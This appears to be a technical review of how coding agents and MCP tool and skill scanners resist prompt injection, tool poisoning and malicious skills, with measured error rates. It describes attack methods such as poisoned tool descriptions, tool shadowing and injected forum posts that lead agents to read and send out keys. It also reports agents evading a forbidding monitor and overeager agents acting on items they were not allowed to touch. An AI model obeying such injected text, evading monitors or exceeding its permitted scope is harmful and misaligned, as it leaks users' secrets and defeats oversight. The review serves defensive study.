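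But the comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. If those systems flag auto mode sessions more often for minor problems, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm will be lower even if auto mode prevents nothing. The number of harmful sessions per 1,000 sessions of each kind would be more informative. The comparison is also weak evidence about injection, because it doesn't separate attacks from the agent's own mistakes.

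### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test for prompt injection. The company used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with attacks aimed at harms such as data theft, financial fraud and credential phishing, and ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. The result was the same for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

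Zero successes don't establish a rate of zero. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of success. The highest *p* that would still produce no successes in *n* independent attempts 5 percent of the time is the usual 95 percent upper bound:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound would be 3/720, or about 0.4 percent. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to end the same way. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4 percent. The right bound is somewhere between the two.

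Even the 4 percent bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against the older Opus 4.7, so none was adapted to the newer models or to auto mode.

The test also shows little about what auto mode adds, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. In bypass mode, which has no classifier or probes, only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

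The Codex results are more useful on this point. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 19.03 percent of attempts with full access and 5.83 percent with auto-review, or roughly 137 and 42 of 720. Auto-review seems to have stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools for both products, without the safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions, so the comparison doesn't cover either company's full defences.

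### When every step looks reasonable

In July 2026, Milanov and Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute showed that an attacker could get both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in auto-review mode to run malicious code. In August, Johann Rehberger of the Embrace The Red blog reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in 10 of 15 runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

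Rehberger cautions that his samples are too small to give a general success rate. They also don't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, because he was looking for an attack that worked on this product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the AI Now demonstration affected Sonnet 5. That model also had a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test.

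A classifier that judges one action at a time has a basic difficulty here. What an action does depends on the state of the machine as well as on the command. If *s*ₖ is the state after *k* actions and *a*ₖ₊₁ is the next action, then

```
s_(k+1) = f(s_k, a_(k+1))
```

Claude Code's classifier receives the agent's actions but has to infer most of the state they act on. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script because its text was part of an earlier call, but it can't read files that came from somewhere else. For example, the command to run a project's tests is the same whether the tests are safe or malicious, so the classifier can't tell from the command alone if running them is dangerous.

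Willison gives the example of a package whose setup instructions include downloading files with a helper program before running the tests. Even if the helper is malicious, each step looks like ordinary setup, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it. The classifier could refuse every command that depends on outside files, but then the agent could hardly build or test anything. A reviewer that can open files, like Codex's, would catch some of these cases, though it can't read every dependency of a large project. Labels like those in FIDES avoid this guesswork, but they block a lot of legitimate work.

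The same lack of context can make the classifier block the right action. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. He says the company regards auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and regards operating system isolation and limits on network access as the real security boundary. That position seems correct, and OpenAI likewise warns that auto-review is no guarantee. But it is somewhat inconsistent with Anthropic's announcement a few weeks earlier, which emphasized the zero successes, and Rehberger complains of mixed messages.

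### Requests with unclear limits

The most detailed independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), concerns overeager agents. Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale files. Many requests were vague about which items to act on, but each had a definite list of items the agent was allowed to touch. The agent, running Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, took or attempted 253 actions that would change something.

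| Actions | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, but Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. They designed the requests to be ambiguous and put forbidden items next to permitted ones. Another language model judged the actions and agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 that the researchers checked.

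When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting an object, it often edited the file that listed the objects, and the test counted this as a deletion. On a real system, editing a local list might delete nothing. Such an edit would matter in projects where files in the repository control live servers, and Anthropic's argument that developers can review edits later is much weaker for those projects.

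The results for reviewed actions are stronger evidence of a weakness in auto mode. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include cancelling a job when the request is vague and the agent guesses which job is meant. In the test, auto mode let through 17 of 32 unauthorised job cancellations, and only two of those 17 were made through file edits.

Agents may also keep trying after a refusal. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites a September benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues in which each of 50 tasks required an operation that a monitor forbade. Without being told to evade the monitor, some models got around it in up to 88 percent of cases when given three tries per task. The limit on repeated blocks is therefore important. In March, Anthropic said that reaching this limit would end an unattended session. According to the current documentation, the blocked action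 doesn't run but the session continues, so the agent can try again.

### Changes since the tests

The March error rates are for an older version of auto mode. The default classifier model is now Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, and on many connections Anthropic's servers review the actions. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

A release on 1 September, a few days after Rehberger's post, added rules against collecting a cloud machine's own credentials, evading network limits and accessing neighbouring containers. It also made Claude Code ask before the agent first reads a file outside the project. It is unclear from the release notes whether these changes would have stopped his attack.

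The classifier now also checks commits and pushes for changes that would send secrets out later, for example when a build server runs the new code. This partly offsets the exemption for project edits. Users can also have the classifier review every shell command, including those that a narrow allow rule would otherwise approve.

The most promising change combines the classifier with the sandbox. A sandboxed command in Claude Code has no network access by default. The agent must list the sites a command needs, the classifier reviews the list with the command, and the sandbox allows access to only those sites for that command. If the classifier misjudges what a setup script will do, the script still can't contact an unlisted server. The script could still misuse a listed site, so a general file-sharing service would be a poor choice to approve.

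## Checking tool descriptions for hidden instructions

Auto mode and auto-review check an action after the model has proposed it. A harness can check a tool definition earlier, before the model reads it. This looks like a good time to stop tool poisoning, because the attacker's text has to be in a short document that the server sends in advance. Detecting that text is difficult because legitimate definitions also contain instructions to the model, such as which tool to call first and what to put in each parameter.

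### How an unused tool can steer an agent

The model has to compare the available tools to choose one, so it reads every description in its context, including those of tools it never calls. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, write the choice as a function:

```
(T_c, A_c) = F(Q, T_T ∪ T_M)
```

*Q* is the user's request, T_T is the set of tools from honest servers, and T_M is the set from malicious ones. The model *F* receives both sets when it picks a tool T_c and its arguments A_c, so text in a malicious definition can change a call to an honest tool.

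Suppose a user asks an agent to create a folder, and an unrelated tool's description contains an instruction to read a private key file first. The agent then calls a file reader that belongs to a legitimate server. In a subtler version, the agent calls the tool the user wanted but with an argument the attacker chose, such as a different recipient for an email. The malicious tool never runs in either case, so the session log shows only familiar tools, and blocking calls to the malicious server doesn't prevent the attack.

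Poisoned definitions also get around CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from its main model. That model still needs the tool definitions to write its program. If a description leads it to write the attacker's address into the program, CaMeL records the address as coming from the user and allows the email. Wang and colleagues analyze this case but didn't test it against CaMeL.

A malicious server can also interfere with other tools through tool shadowing. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the server can register a tool with the same name as a legitimate one, or claim in a description that every other call must go through its own tool first. The paper cites a case disclosed by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a fact-of-the-day tool caused an agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker's phone number.

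### The fields a checker must read

This invented definition is harmless. The numbers mark the places where a server's author can put text that the model may read.

```
{
  "name": "run_tests",                                      (1)
  "description": "Runs the tests and returns the failures.", (2)
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "folder": {                                           (3)
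        "type": "string",
        "description": "Folder that contains the tests."    (4)
      }
    },
    "required": ["folder"]
  },
  "annotations": { "title": "Run tests" }                   (5)
}
```

1. The tool's name can copy the name of another tool, so a checker has to compare it with the names from every other connected server.
2. Most known attacks use the tool's description.
3. A parameter's name and type show what the tool can receive. A tool that adds two numbers has no need for a third parameter that accepts any text, and such a parameter is a convenient way to carry out a stolen file.
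4. Each parameter has a description of its own, which the model reads when it fills in the arguments. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCPThreatHive*, warn that attackers can hide instructions here as well.
5. Annotations can contain text too. In tests by Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, an attack placed in the annotations succeeded 24.3 percent of the time, close to the 27.2 percent for attacks in ordinary descriptions.

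The checker should read the raw text, because a dialog may cut off a long description and some characters are invisible on screen. Even a complete check of a tool's definition doesn't cover what the tool returns when the agent calls it.

### Four checks that share a name

Vendors and researchers often describe any of the following as anomaly detection, but only the last one measures how unusual a definition is.

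| Check | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known patterns | The definition | Search for listed phrases, tags, file paths and web addresses | A match and its position | Misses new wording, flags honest definitions that mention other tools |
| Meaning | The definition | Score the text with a trained classifier, or ask a language model to judge it | A probability or a verdict | Misses attacks unlike its training examples, flags firm but honest advice |
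| Description against code | The definition and the server's source code | Compare the stated purpose with the files, addresses and commands the code uses | A list of mismatches | Misses code on a remote server, flags incomplete documentation |
| Distance from normal | The definition and a collection of ordinary ones | Turn each into numbers and measure how far the new one lies from the rest | A score to compare with a threshold | Misses attacks that look ordinary, flags unusual honest tools |

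Pattern matching is fast and takes little compute, but it misses many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner with three rules, which looked for a command followed by a tool name or web address, for encoded text, and for descriptions over 500 characters. The scanner rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2 percent). The rule about commands accounted for every rejection. Six of the nine false alarms were definitions that recommended another tool from the same server. Many of the attacks that got through were never in the description, and others used wording that the rules didn't cover, such as a statement of company policy.

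### What MCP-Guard and MCP-Scan catch

MCP-Guard combines patterns with two checks of meaning. Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, describe three stages:

1. A set of pattern detectors looks for things like sensitive file paths, shell commands and a tag that attackers use to mark text as important. A serious match ends the check, and the system rejects the definition.
2. A text classifier, which the researchers trained on examples of attacks, estimates the probability that the text is malicious.
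3. A general language model reads the text and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". Its answer is final unless it is unsure, in which case the system rejects the text if the classifier's probability is above a threshold, for example 0.45.

Invariant Labs built MCP-Scan after discovering tool poisoning, according to *MCPXKIT* (2025). It examines the definitions of the servers in a developer's configuration and can also monitor traffic between the agent and the server. Xing and colleagues compared it with their own system, using GPT-4o mini as the language model in both. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

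| System | Attacks missed, of 432 | Harmless items flagged, of 621 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Guard, patterns only | 264 (61.1%) | 4 (0.6%) |
| MCP-Guard, classifier only | 28 (6.5%) | 14 (2.3%) |
| GPT-4o mini only | 13 (3.0%) | 36 (5.8%) |
| MCP-Guard, all three stages | 2 (0.5%) | 40 (6.4%) |
| MCP-Scan | 62 (14.4%) | 1 (0.2%) |

The pattern detectors missed three in five attacks on the mixed set. The researchers had made them stricter about what counts as a match because a false alarm at this stage can't be corrected later. In separate tests, six of the detectors found 98.6 percent of attacks on average, because the researchers tested each one only on the kind of attack it was written for.

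The full pipeline missed almost nothing, but its false alarms would be a burden. A developer with ten servers of nine tools each would see about six harmless tools flagged (90 × 0.064). With MCP-Scan, the same developer would probably see none. Which system is better depends on whether someone has time to examine the flagged tools.

These results probably overstate MCP-Guard's performance. The researchers trained its classifier on four-fifths of their own benchmark and tested it on the remaining fifth, and they had generated many of the attacks in both parts with GPT-4. The benchmark also includes database and shell commands, which are easier to recognise than a polite request to read a file first. Nobody adapted the attacks to either system, whereas Nasr and colleagues broke similar filters by adapting theirs.

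### Comparing the description with the code

A poisoned tool can have harmless code. For example, a function may only add two numbers while its description contains an instruction to read a password file. Comparing the description with the code would expose the mismatch without a list of suspicious phrases. It should also catch the reverse case, in which the description mentions only simple arithmetic but the code contacts an outside server.

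There is little evidence on how well comparing a tool's description with its behaviour works. *MCPGuard* is mostly a survey, although its title refers to automatic detection of vulnerabilities. It presents AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from Tencent, but reports no error rates for it. *MCPXKIT* describes the scanner as a language model that examines a server's project and relates its findings to a list of known risks. The scanner therefore reviews code for known problems and only partly compares descriptions with behaviour.

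Comparing a tool's description with its code is impossible when the server runs on someone else's machine and its code isn't public. Even when the code is available, a mismatch may be harmless. For example, "Use this tool before editing a file" is useful advice, but nothing in the code would correspond to it.

### Measuring what is unusual

The fourth kind of check would compare a new definition with a large collection of ordinary ones. For a single feature such as length, the usual score is *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ, where *x* is the new value, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. If ordinary descriptions averaged 150 characters with a standard deviation of 70, one of 500 characters would score 5, which is very unusual. But a short attack would score close to zero. The 500-character rule in Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner is a crude form of this check. The rule flagged only two attack scenarios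 and three harmless descriptions, and found nothing that the rule about commands had missed.

Neither MCP-Guard nor MCP-Scan uses anomaly detection, which would measure how much a tool definition differs from normal ones. MCP-Guard's classifier is statistical, in that it learned from examples, but it checks for similarity to known attacks. MindGuard does check for anomalies, but in the model's calls rather than in the tool definitions.

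MindGuard uses attention, the numbers inside a language model that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. When the model proposes a call, MindGuard adds up the squared attention from the call to each tool definition and to the user's request, after removing tokens that attract attention in almost any text. For every tool that the model did not call, it then calculates

```
ratio = influence of the uncalled tool
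        / (influence of the request + influence of the called tool)
```

In a normal call, the request and the called tool have the most influence, so the ratio is small. With invented influence values of 0.1 for the uncalled tool, 0.3 for the request and 0.5 for the called tool, the ratio is 0.125. If a poisoned description raises the uncalled tool's influence to 0.9 and lowers the request's to 0.1, the ratio is 1.5. MindGuard flags the call if any ratio exceeds a threshold, and that ratio also identifies the tool responsible.

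Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen3-8B, the choice of threshold had these effects:

| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | Normal calls flagged, poisoned tool present | Normal calls flagged, no poisoned tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The test included only 68 poisoned calls for this model, so 91.2 percent is 62 calls. The paper's headline figure is an average precision of 94 to 99 percent, which summarises performance over all thresholds. It comes from the easier comparison, in which the normal calls had no poisoned tool in the context. With a poisoned tool in the context, average precision ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

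A developer who uses a commercial model can't run MindGuard because vendors don't expose the model's attention, though the vendor could run it. The researchers argue that an attacker would struggle to influence a call without drawing the model's attention, but they didn't test an attack designed to do this, and they acknowledge that attention doesn't prove causation. Honest definitions that refer to other tools may also cause false alarms in MindGuard, as they did in the pattern scanner.

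### Seven clients in November 2025

A scanner helps only if someone runs it. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard checked whether popular MCP clients inspect tool definitions themselves (*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, 2026). In November 2025 they connected seven clients to a malicious server and tried four poisoned tools. Their descriptions contained instructions to read secret files, to log the use of all other tools, to show a link with a hidden destination, and to download and run a script.

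| Client | Secret files | Logging | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

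"Unsafe" means the attack finished undetected, and "partial" means it ran with some warning or limit. None of the clients systematically scanned definitions when a server registered them. Five didn't validate them at all, while Cline and Gemini CLI had basic checks with large gaps.

Most of the protection came from the model. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue resisted the secret-files attack because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to read the files, according to the paper's text. A developer who switched one of these clients to a weaker model would lose that protection. The protection from the clients themselves was often accidental. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were safe from the disguised link because a terminal doesn't display such links, and Continue showed the real address when the user hovered over it.

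The paper is inconsistent about what protected Cline. The text attributes the protection to the model, but the tables attribute it to pattern detection in the client, apparently because Cline replied with a warning about "an important security concern". The model seems the more likely explanation, since a model could easily have written that reply and the paper describes no code in Cline that looks for patterns.

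Other details also make the ranking of clients uncertain. The paper doesn't report repeated runs. Cursor used its default selection of models, so its four failures may reflect the models as well as the editor. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script "when explicitly instructed", so it's unclear whether the poisoned description was enough by itself. All seven products have since changed. The finding about missing validation is more reliable than the ranking because it doesn't depend on how a model responded.

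### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

Researchers need to run the same models through different software to separate the model's contribution from the software's. Shaikh and Montaruli did this in a study they presented in November 2026. They tested 18 models with eleven agent frameworks, which are programming libraries, such as LangChain, for building agents, and with OpenAI's plain programming interface. They ran each combination on 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 tests.

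In each test, the agent had access to a legitimate server with five tools for files and web requests, a malicious server with a poisoned tool, and a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers gave the agent a harmless request and recorded every tool call. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's and logged everything it received.

The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 tests that produced a verdict, or 22.9 percent. Theft was confirmed in only 255 tests, or 2.8 percent of the 9,215, where the secret reached the attacker's server. In 487 others, the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret, and in the remaining 1,371 the agent made a harmful call but nothing arrived. The 2.8 percent figure understates the danger, because 1,067 of the harmful calls went to tools on the malicious server that the researchers had built to do nothing. A real attacker's tools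 would have sent the data on.

The model made an enormous difference:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer models weren't always safer, since the older Mistral Large 2 had a rate of 21.6 percent. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the tool description as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

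Nine of the twelve frameworks had rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to any check of the text:

- **AG2 (4.6 percent)** rarely completed the outgoing call that an attack needed, although the models still proposed it.
- **Pydantic AI (16.6 percent)** refuses to register two tools with the same name, which stopped 250 tests before the model read anything. In its remaining tests the rate was 25 percent, the same as elsewhere.
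- **smolagents (34.4 percent)** presents tools to the model as pieces of Python code, which may bypass training that taught models to be careful with ordinary tool definitions.

Shaikh and Montaruli's conclusion that all the resistance they saw came from the models is slightly too strong. The averages of the nine frameworks are close, but a single model's rates typically varied by about 10 percentage points across frameworks, and Llama 4 Maverick's varied by 36.5. A developer who has already chosen a model may still gain or lose some safety by choosing a different framework, though the study gives no simple rule for predicting which.

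The researchers also read the frameworks' code and found that every one passed descriptions to the model unchecked. They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass on descriptions exactly as the server supplies them. Microsoft said that AutoGen's documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of the MCP development kit said they expect the host application to review tool calls. Each answer is reasonable for a single component, since a library that silently rewrote descriptions would break legitimate tools. But Huang and colleagues had found that the host applications didn't check definitions either.

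The study is a limited guide to coding agents. It tested libraries, not finished products like Claude Code, which add permission rules and sandboxes. Each test was a single request, and the scenarios came from published attacks, so the best models may have seen similar ones in training.

### Attacks built from harmless tools

All the checks so far are designed for attacks that involve at least one malicious tool. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that use only legitimate tools. A user asks an agent for recent forum posts about a conference, and the agent fetches them with a forum tool. One post contains instructions addressed to AI assistants. Following them, the agent reads a file of access keys with a file tool and sends the contents out with an email tool.

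A scanner that checks the three definitions finds nothing, because each description is accurate and each program works as described. The attacker's text reaches the agent only in a tool result, after the scan. The attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to install anything. MindGuard's standard ratio would also miss the attack, because it measures the influence of uncalled tools, not of earlier results.

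The harm a tool can do depends on which other tools the agent has. If an agent has *a* tools that bring in outside text, *b* that read private data and *c* that can send data out, an attacker can choose among *a* × *b* × *c* three-tool chains. For example, four, three and five such tools make 60 chains, and adding one more sending tool makes 72. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers and found 1,062 (8.7 percent) that could play a part in such an attack, spread over 27.2 percent of the servers. A chain can also cross servers, so its tools can come from unrelated publishers.

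*MCPThreatHive* reports that existing scanners, including MCP-Scan, examine tools one at a time and can't model these combinations. That claim may be too broad, because the paper promotes its own platform, and Xing and colleagues list dangerous data flows between tools among the things MCP-Scan looks for. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a wider review, also finds that most defences concentrate on individual tools, with persistent gaps in the host application, which brings the tools together.

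A scanner could instead record what each tool can do and warn when the tools together allow a chain. This is close to Meta's Rule of Two, and the warning would be useful for an assistant that has only a calendar and a search tool. A coding agent usually has all three of that rule's properties before the developer installs any servers, so the warning would appear in every session. For such an agent, the harness has to control what moves between tools while they run, using labels like those in FIDES or permissions like those in CapScope.

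## Checking skills before they are installed

A skill is harder to check than a tool definition because its purpose is to give the agent instructions. Most legitimate skills specify files to read and commands to run, and many also install programs, use passwords or contact outside services. A skill for deploying a website may need to do all of these. A reviewer can't reject a skill just for containing commands, so they have to judge whether each command serves the skill's stated task.

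Prompt injection filters can't reliably tell malicious skills from harmless ones. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) ran six filters on 4,000 popular skills that it treated as harmless. Attention Tracker flagged all 4,000, and Data Sentinel flagged 3,979. Llama Guard 3 flagged only six skills, but it also missed 87 percent of the malicious skills in the same test.

An attacker can also split an attack between a skill's prose and its scripts. Guo and colleagues define a skill as a pair (*M*, *C*), where *M* is the SKILL.md file and *C* is the set of scripts. In a mixed attack, *M* might direct the agent to download a settings file, which a script in *C* then loads. Many legitimate skills do one or the other, so a checker that reads only the prose or only the scripts may find nothing wrong. Once the user installs the skill, both parts act with the authority the user gave it.

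### Malicious skills in two public registries

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched for malicious skills among 98,380 that they collected in January 2026. The skills came from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that list skills stored on GitHub. The search had four steps:

1. **Patterns.** A program searched every SKILL.md file and script for 14 suspicious behaviours, such as collecting access keys or running code from an outside site.
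2. **Reading by a model.** GPT-5.2 read the instructions for attempts to override the user, hide directions or steer the agent towards unsafe actions. The first two steps produced 4,287 candidates.
3. **Execution.** Each candidate ran several times in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys, with a limit of 60 seconds. Monitoring software recorded its files, processes and network traffic. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious.
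4. **Review.** Two researchers independently compared the behaviour of all 762 with their documentation, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The confirmed skills make up 0.16 percent of the collection. Earlier scans without this confirmation gave much higher figures. One flagged 26.1 percent of skills as potentially risky, and Cisco's Skill Scanner rated 10.7 percent as critical. Most of the 605 skills that the reviewers examined but didn't confirm were harmless tools that looked dangerous for legitimate reasons, such as password managers and security testing programs.

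However, the count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum. The researchers never ran the skills that matched no pattern. They also re-examined a tenth of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed and judged that 1.9 percent of this sample were attacks they had missed, which would mean about 78 in the whole group. Another 93.2 percent of the sample contained code that had stayed dormant during the test. If one in ten such skills across the whole group was malicious, the true total would be about four times the confirmed number.

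One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 skills. These skills impersonated well-known brands and shared 26 identical lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials, but they also installed a program from an outside server. Another attacker copied a legitimate 484-line skill for editing presentations and added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's file. An email skill contained instructions to secretly copy messages to an attacker.

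Liu and colleagues found 532 of the 632 harmful features in these skills (84.2 percent) in SKILL.md files and 8.5 percent in scripts. They conclude that detection has to start with natural language. But they classed only 209 of the 632 features as attacks through instructions to the agent, so at least 323 of the 532 features in SKILL.md must have been something else, such as a command to download and run a program. A scanner that extracted commands from the prose could look for many of these without interpreting the rest of the text.

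Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, another marketplace, and these were even more alike. Two accounts had published 81 percent of them, and 86.3 percent had the user or agent install a fake prerequisite before starting the advertised task. A scanner could therefore do well on this collection by recognising a few campaigns. Only 12 skills attacked the agent itself, for example by adding a hook that ran the attacker's code at the start of every later session.

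### Pattern rules and code analysis

Pattern rules work on skills much as they do on tool definitions. They can detect a known malicious program immediately, but they don't show why a skill contains a command.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested YARA, a general system for writing such rules, on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. YARA flagged 73 of the malicious skills and 49 of the harmless ones. It raised more alerts on average for a harmless skill (106) than for a malicious one (60), so a reviewer couldn't tell the two groups apart by counting alerts.

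Code analysis goes further by tracing what a script does with data. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, combine it with pattern rules and three other checks. Each check gives a score from 0 to 100, and the total is

```
S = 0.15·patterns + 0.20·statistics + 0.30·data flow
    + 0.15·imports + 0.10·mismatch + bonus
```

- `patterns` measures how densely the skill uses risky commands and code.
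- `statistics` compares the skill's bytes with those of ordinary skills, which can reveal encoded or encrypted content. This is a form of the anomaly detection that MCP-Guard and MCP-Scan lack.
- `data flow` looks for a chain in which a script reads sensitive data, transforms it and sends it out.
- `imports` looks for unusual combinations of code libraries.
- `mismatch` compares the abilities the skill declares with those its code uses.
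- `bonus` adds 5 points if two independent checks respond, or 10 if at least three do.

SkillsMetric flags any skill that scores 25 points or more. A complete data-flow chain adds 30 points, which is enough to flag a skill on its own. Risky commands add at most 15, so a skill that triggers no other check is not flagged.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they made by inserting attacks into ordinary skills. It detected 26 of 28 skills that stole data, but only 5 of 12 with prompt injections and none of the 11 that damaged the user's files. The skills that damaged files used standard commands for deleting folders, which also appear in legitimate clean-up scripts. Whether a deletion is harmful depends on which folder it removes and whether the user wanted that. The prompt injections it caught contained blocks of code, and its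 checks could not detect ones written only in prose.

The same researchers ran SkillsMetric on the SKILL.md files of 138,133 public skills. It flagged 1.75 percent, but the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools. The run didn't include the skills' scripts, so it gives no reliable estimate of how many public skills are malicious.

### Asking a model to read the skill

A language model can read a skill's prose and scripts together and judge whether they fit the advertised task. A scanner that does this catches many more malicious skills, but it also flags more harmless ones. The table gives Guo and colleagues' results for 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, with percentages calculated from their counts.

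| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a model | 64 (1.6%) | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a model | Rules and a model | 287 (7.3%) | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | A model | 527 (13.4%) | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner without a model | Rules | 2,541 (64.4%) | 384 (9.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 2,814 (71.3%) | 82 (2.1%) |
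| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 3,093 (78.4%) | 4 (0.1%) |

Adding a model to Cisco's scanner cut the share of malicious skills it missed from 64.4 to 7.3 percent, but almost quadrupled its false alarms. The scanners that used models often flagged legitimate skills that installed helper programs, ran shell commands or requested access tokens.

Malicious instructions are still harder to detect than malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2 percent of attacks delivered through code but only 74.8 percent of those delivered through instructions. Its lowest rate was 35.8 percent, for skills that make the agent put biased or false content in its answers. An honest skill for writing marketing copy also directs what the agent should write, so such directions alone don't show that a skill is malicious. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6 percent of the attacks delivered through instructions. The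 paper's abstract wrongly describes the strongest scanner as collapsing on these attacks.

In this test, 3,214 of the malicious skills were synthetic. A model wrote each one from a known attack and a harmless skill, and the researchers kept it only if the behaviour of a real agent in a sandbox confirmed the attack. For attacks through instructions, they also kept skills that the agent recognised as malicious and refused to follow. Some of these skills therefore never succeeded against the test agent, and may be more obvious than those a real attacker would publish.

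A small model trained for this task can be more useful than a large general one. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model to read a SKILL.md file followed by the statement "This AI agent skill is malicious." The model calculates the probabilities that the file supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the statement, and the probability of support becomes the skill's score. A marketplace can then choose the threshold score for sending a skill to review. The general models the researchers tested gave only 13 to 60 different probabilities, so lowering the threshold slightly could flag a large share of harmless skills.

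SkillScreen can't read scripts. When the researchers moved the commands in malicious skills into a script and made the prose look neutral, the share SkillScreen caught at the default threshold fell from 96.6 to 67.5 percent. A model that reads the whole package can avoid this limit, but it still has to predict what the code will do, and the attacker may have written some of the text to mislead it.

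### Running the skill in an instrumented sandbox

Dynamic analysis runs a skill and records its effects. If a script that looks harmless uploads a private key, the upload leaves evidence in the network traffic, even if the script downloaded the harmful part only after it started. Dynamic analysis may miss harmful behavior that begins only after a certain date, on a particular request or in a second session. It may also miss a skill that only biases the agent's answers, because such a skill may create no unusual files or network connections.

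Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, built a dynamic detector called SkillDetonate. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, explain that it starts an agent session with the skill's files and replaces the contents of sensitive files with placeholders. It has two main techniques:

- **Following new instructions.** A skill can produce further instructions while it runs, for example by decoding them from another file. SkillDetonate captures these and gives them to the agent, so that the test covers later stages of an attack.
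- **Following marked data.** Each placeholder contains a marker. SkillDetonate looks for the marker in the agent's context and uses the operating system's records to follow the data through files and programs, even after a program has transformed it.

Suppose a skill for repairing tests also sends out the project's configuration file. The agent would read a marked placeholder instead of the database password. If the skill's script compressed the placeholder before sending it, SkillDetonate would still trace the data back to it and report a leak unless the destination was on its list of trusted sites. SkillDetonate also reports skills that write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

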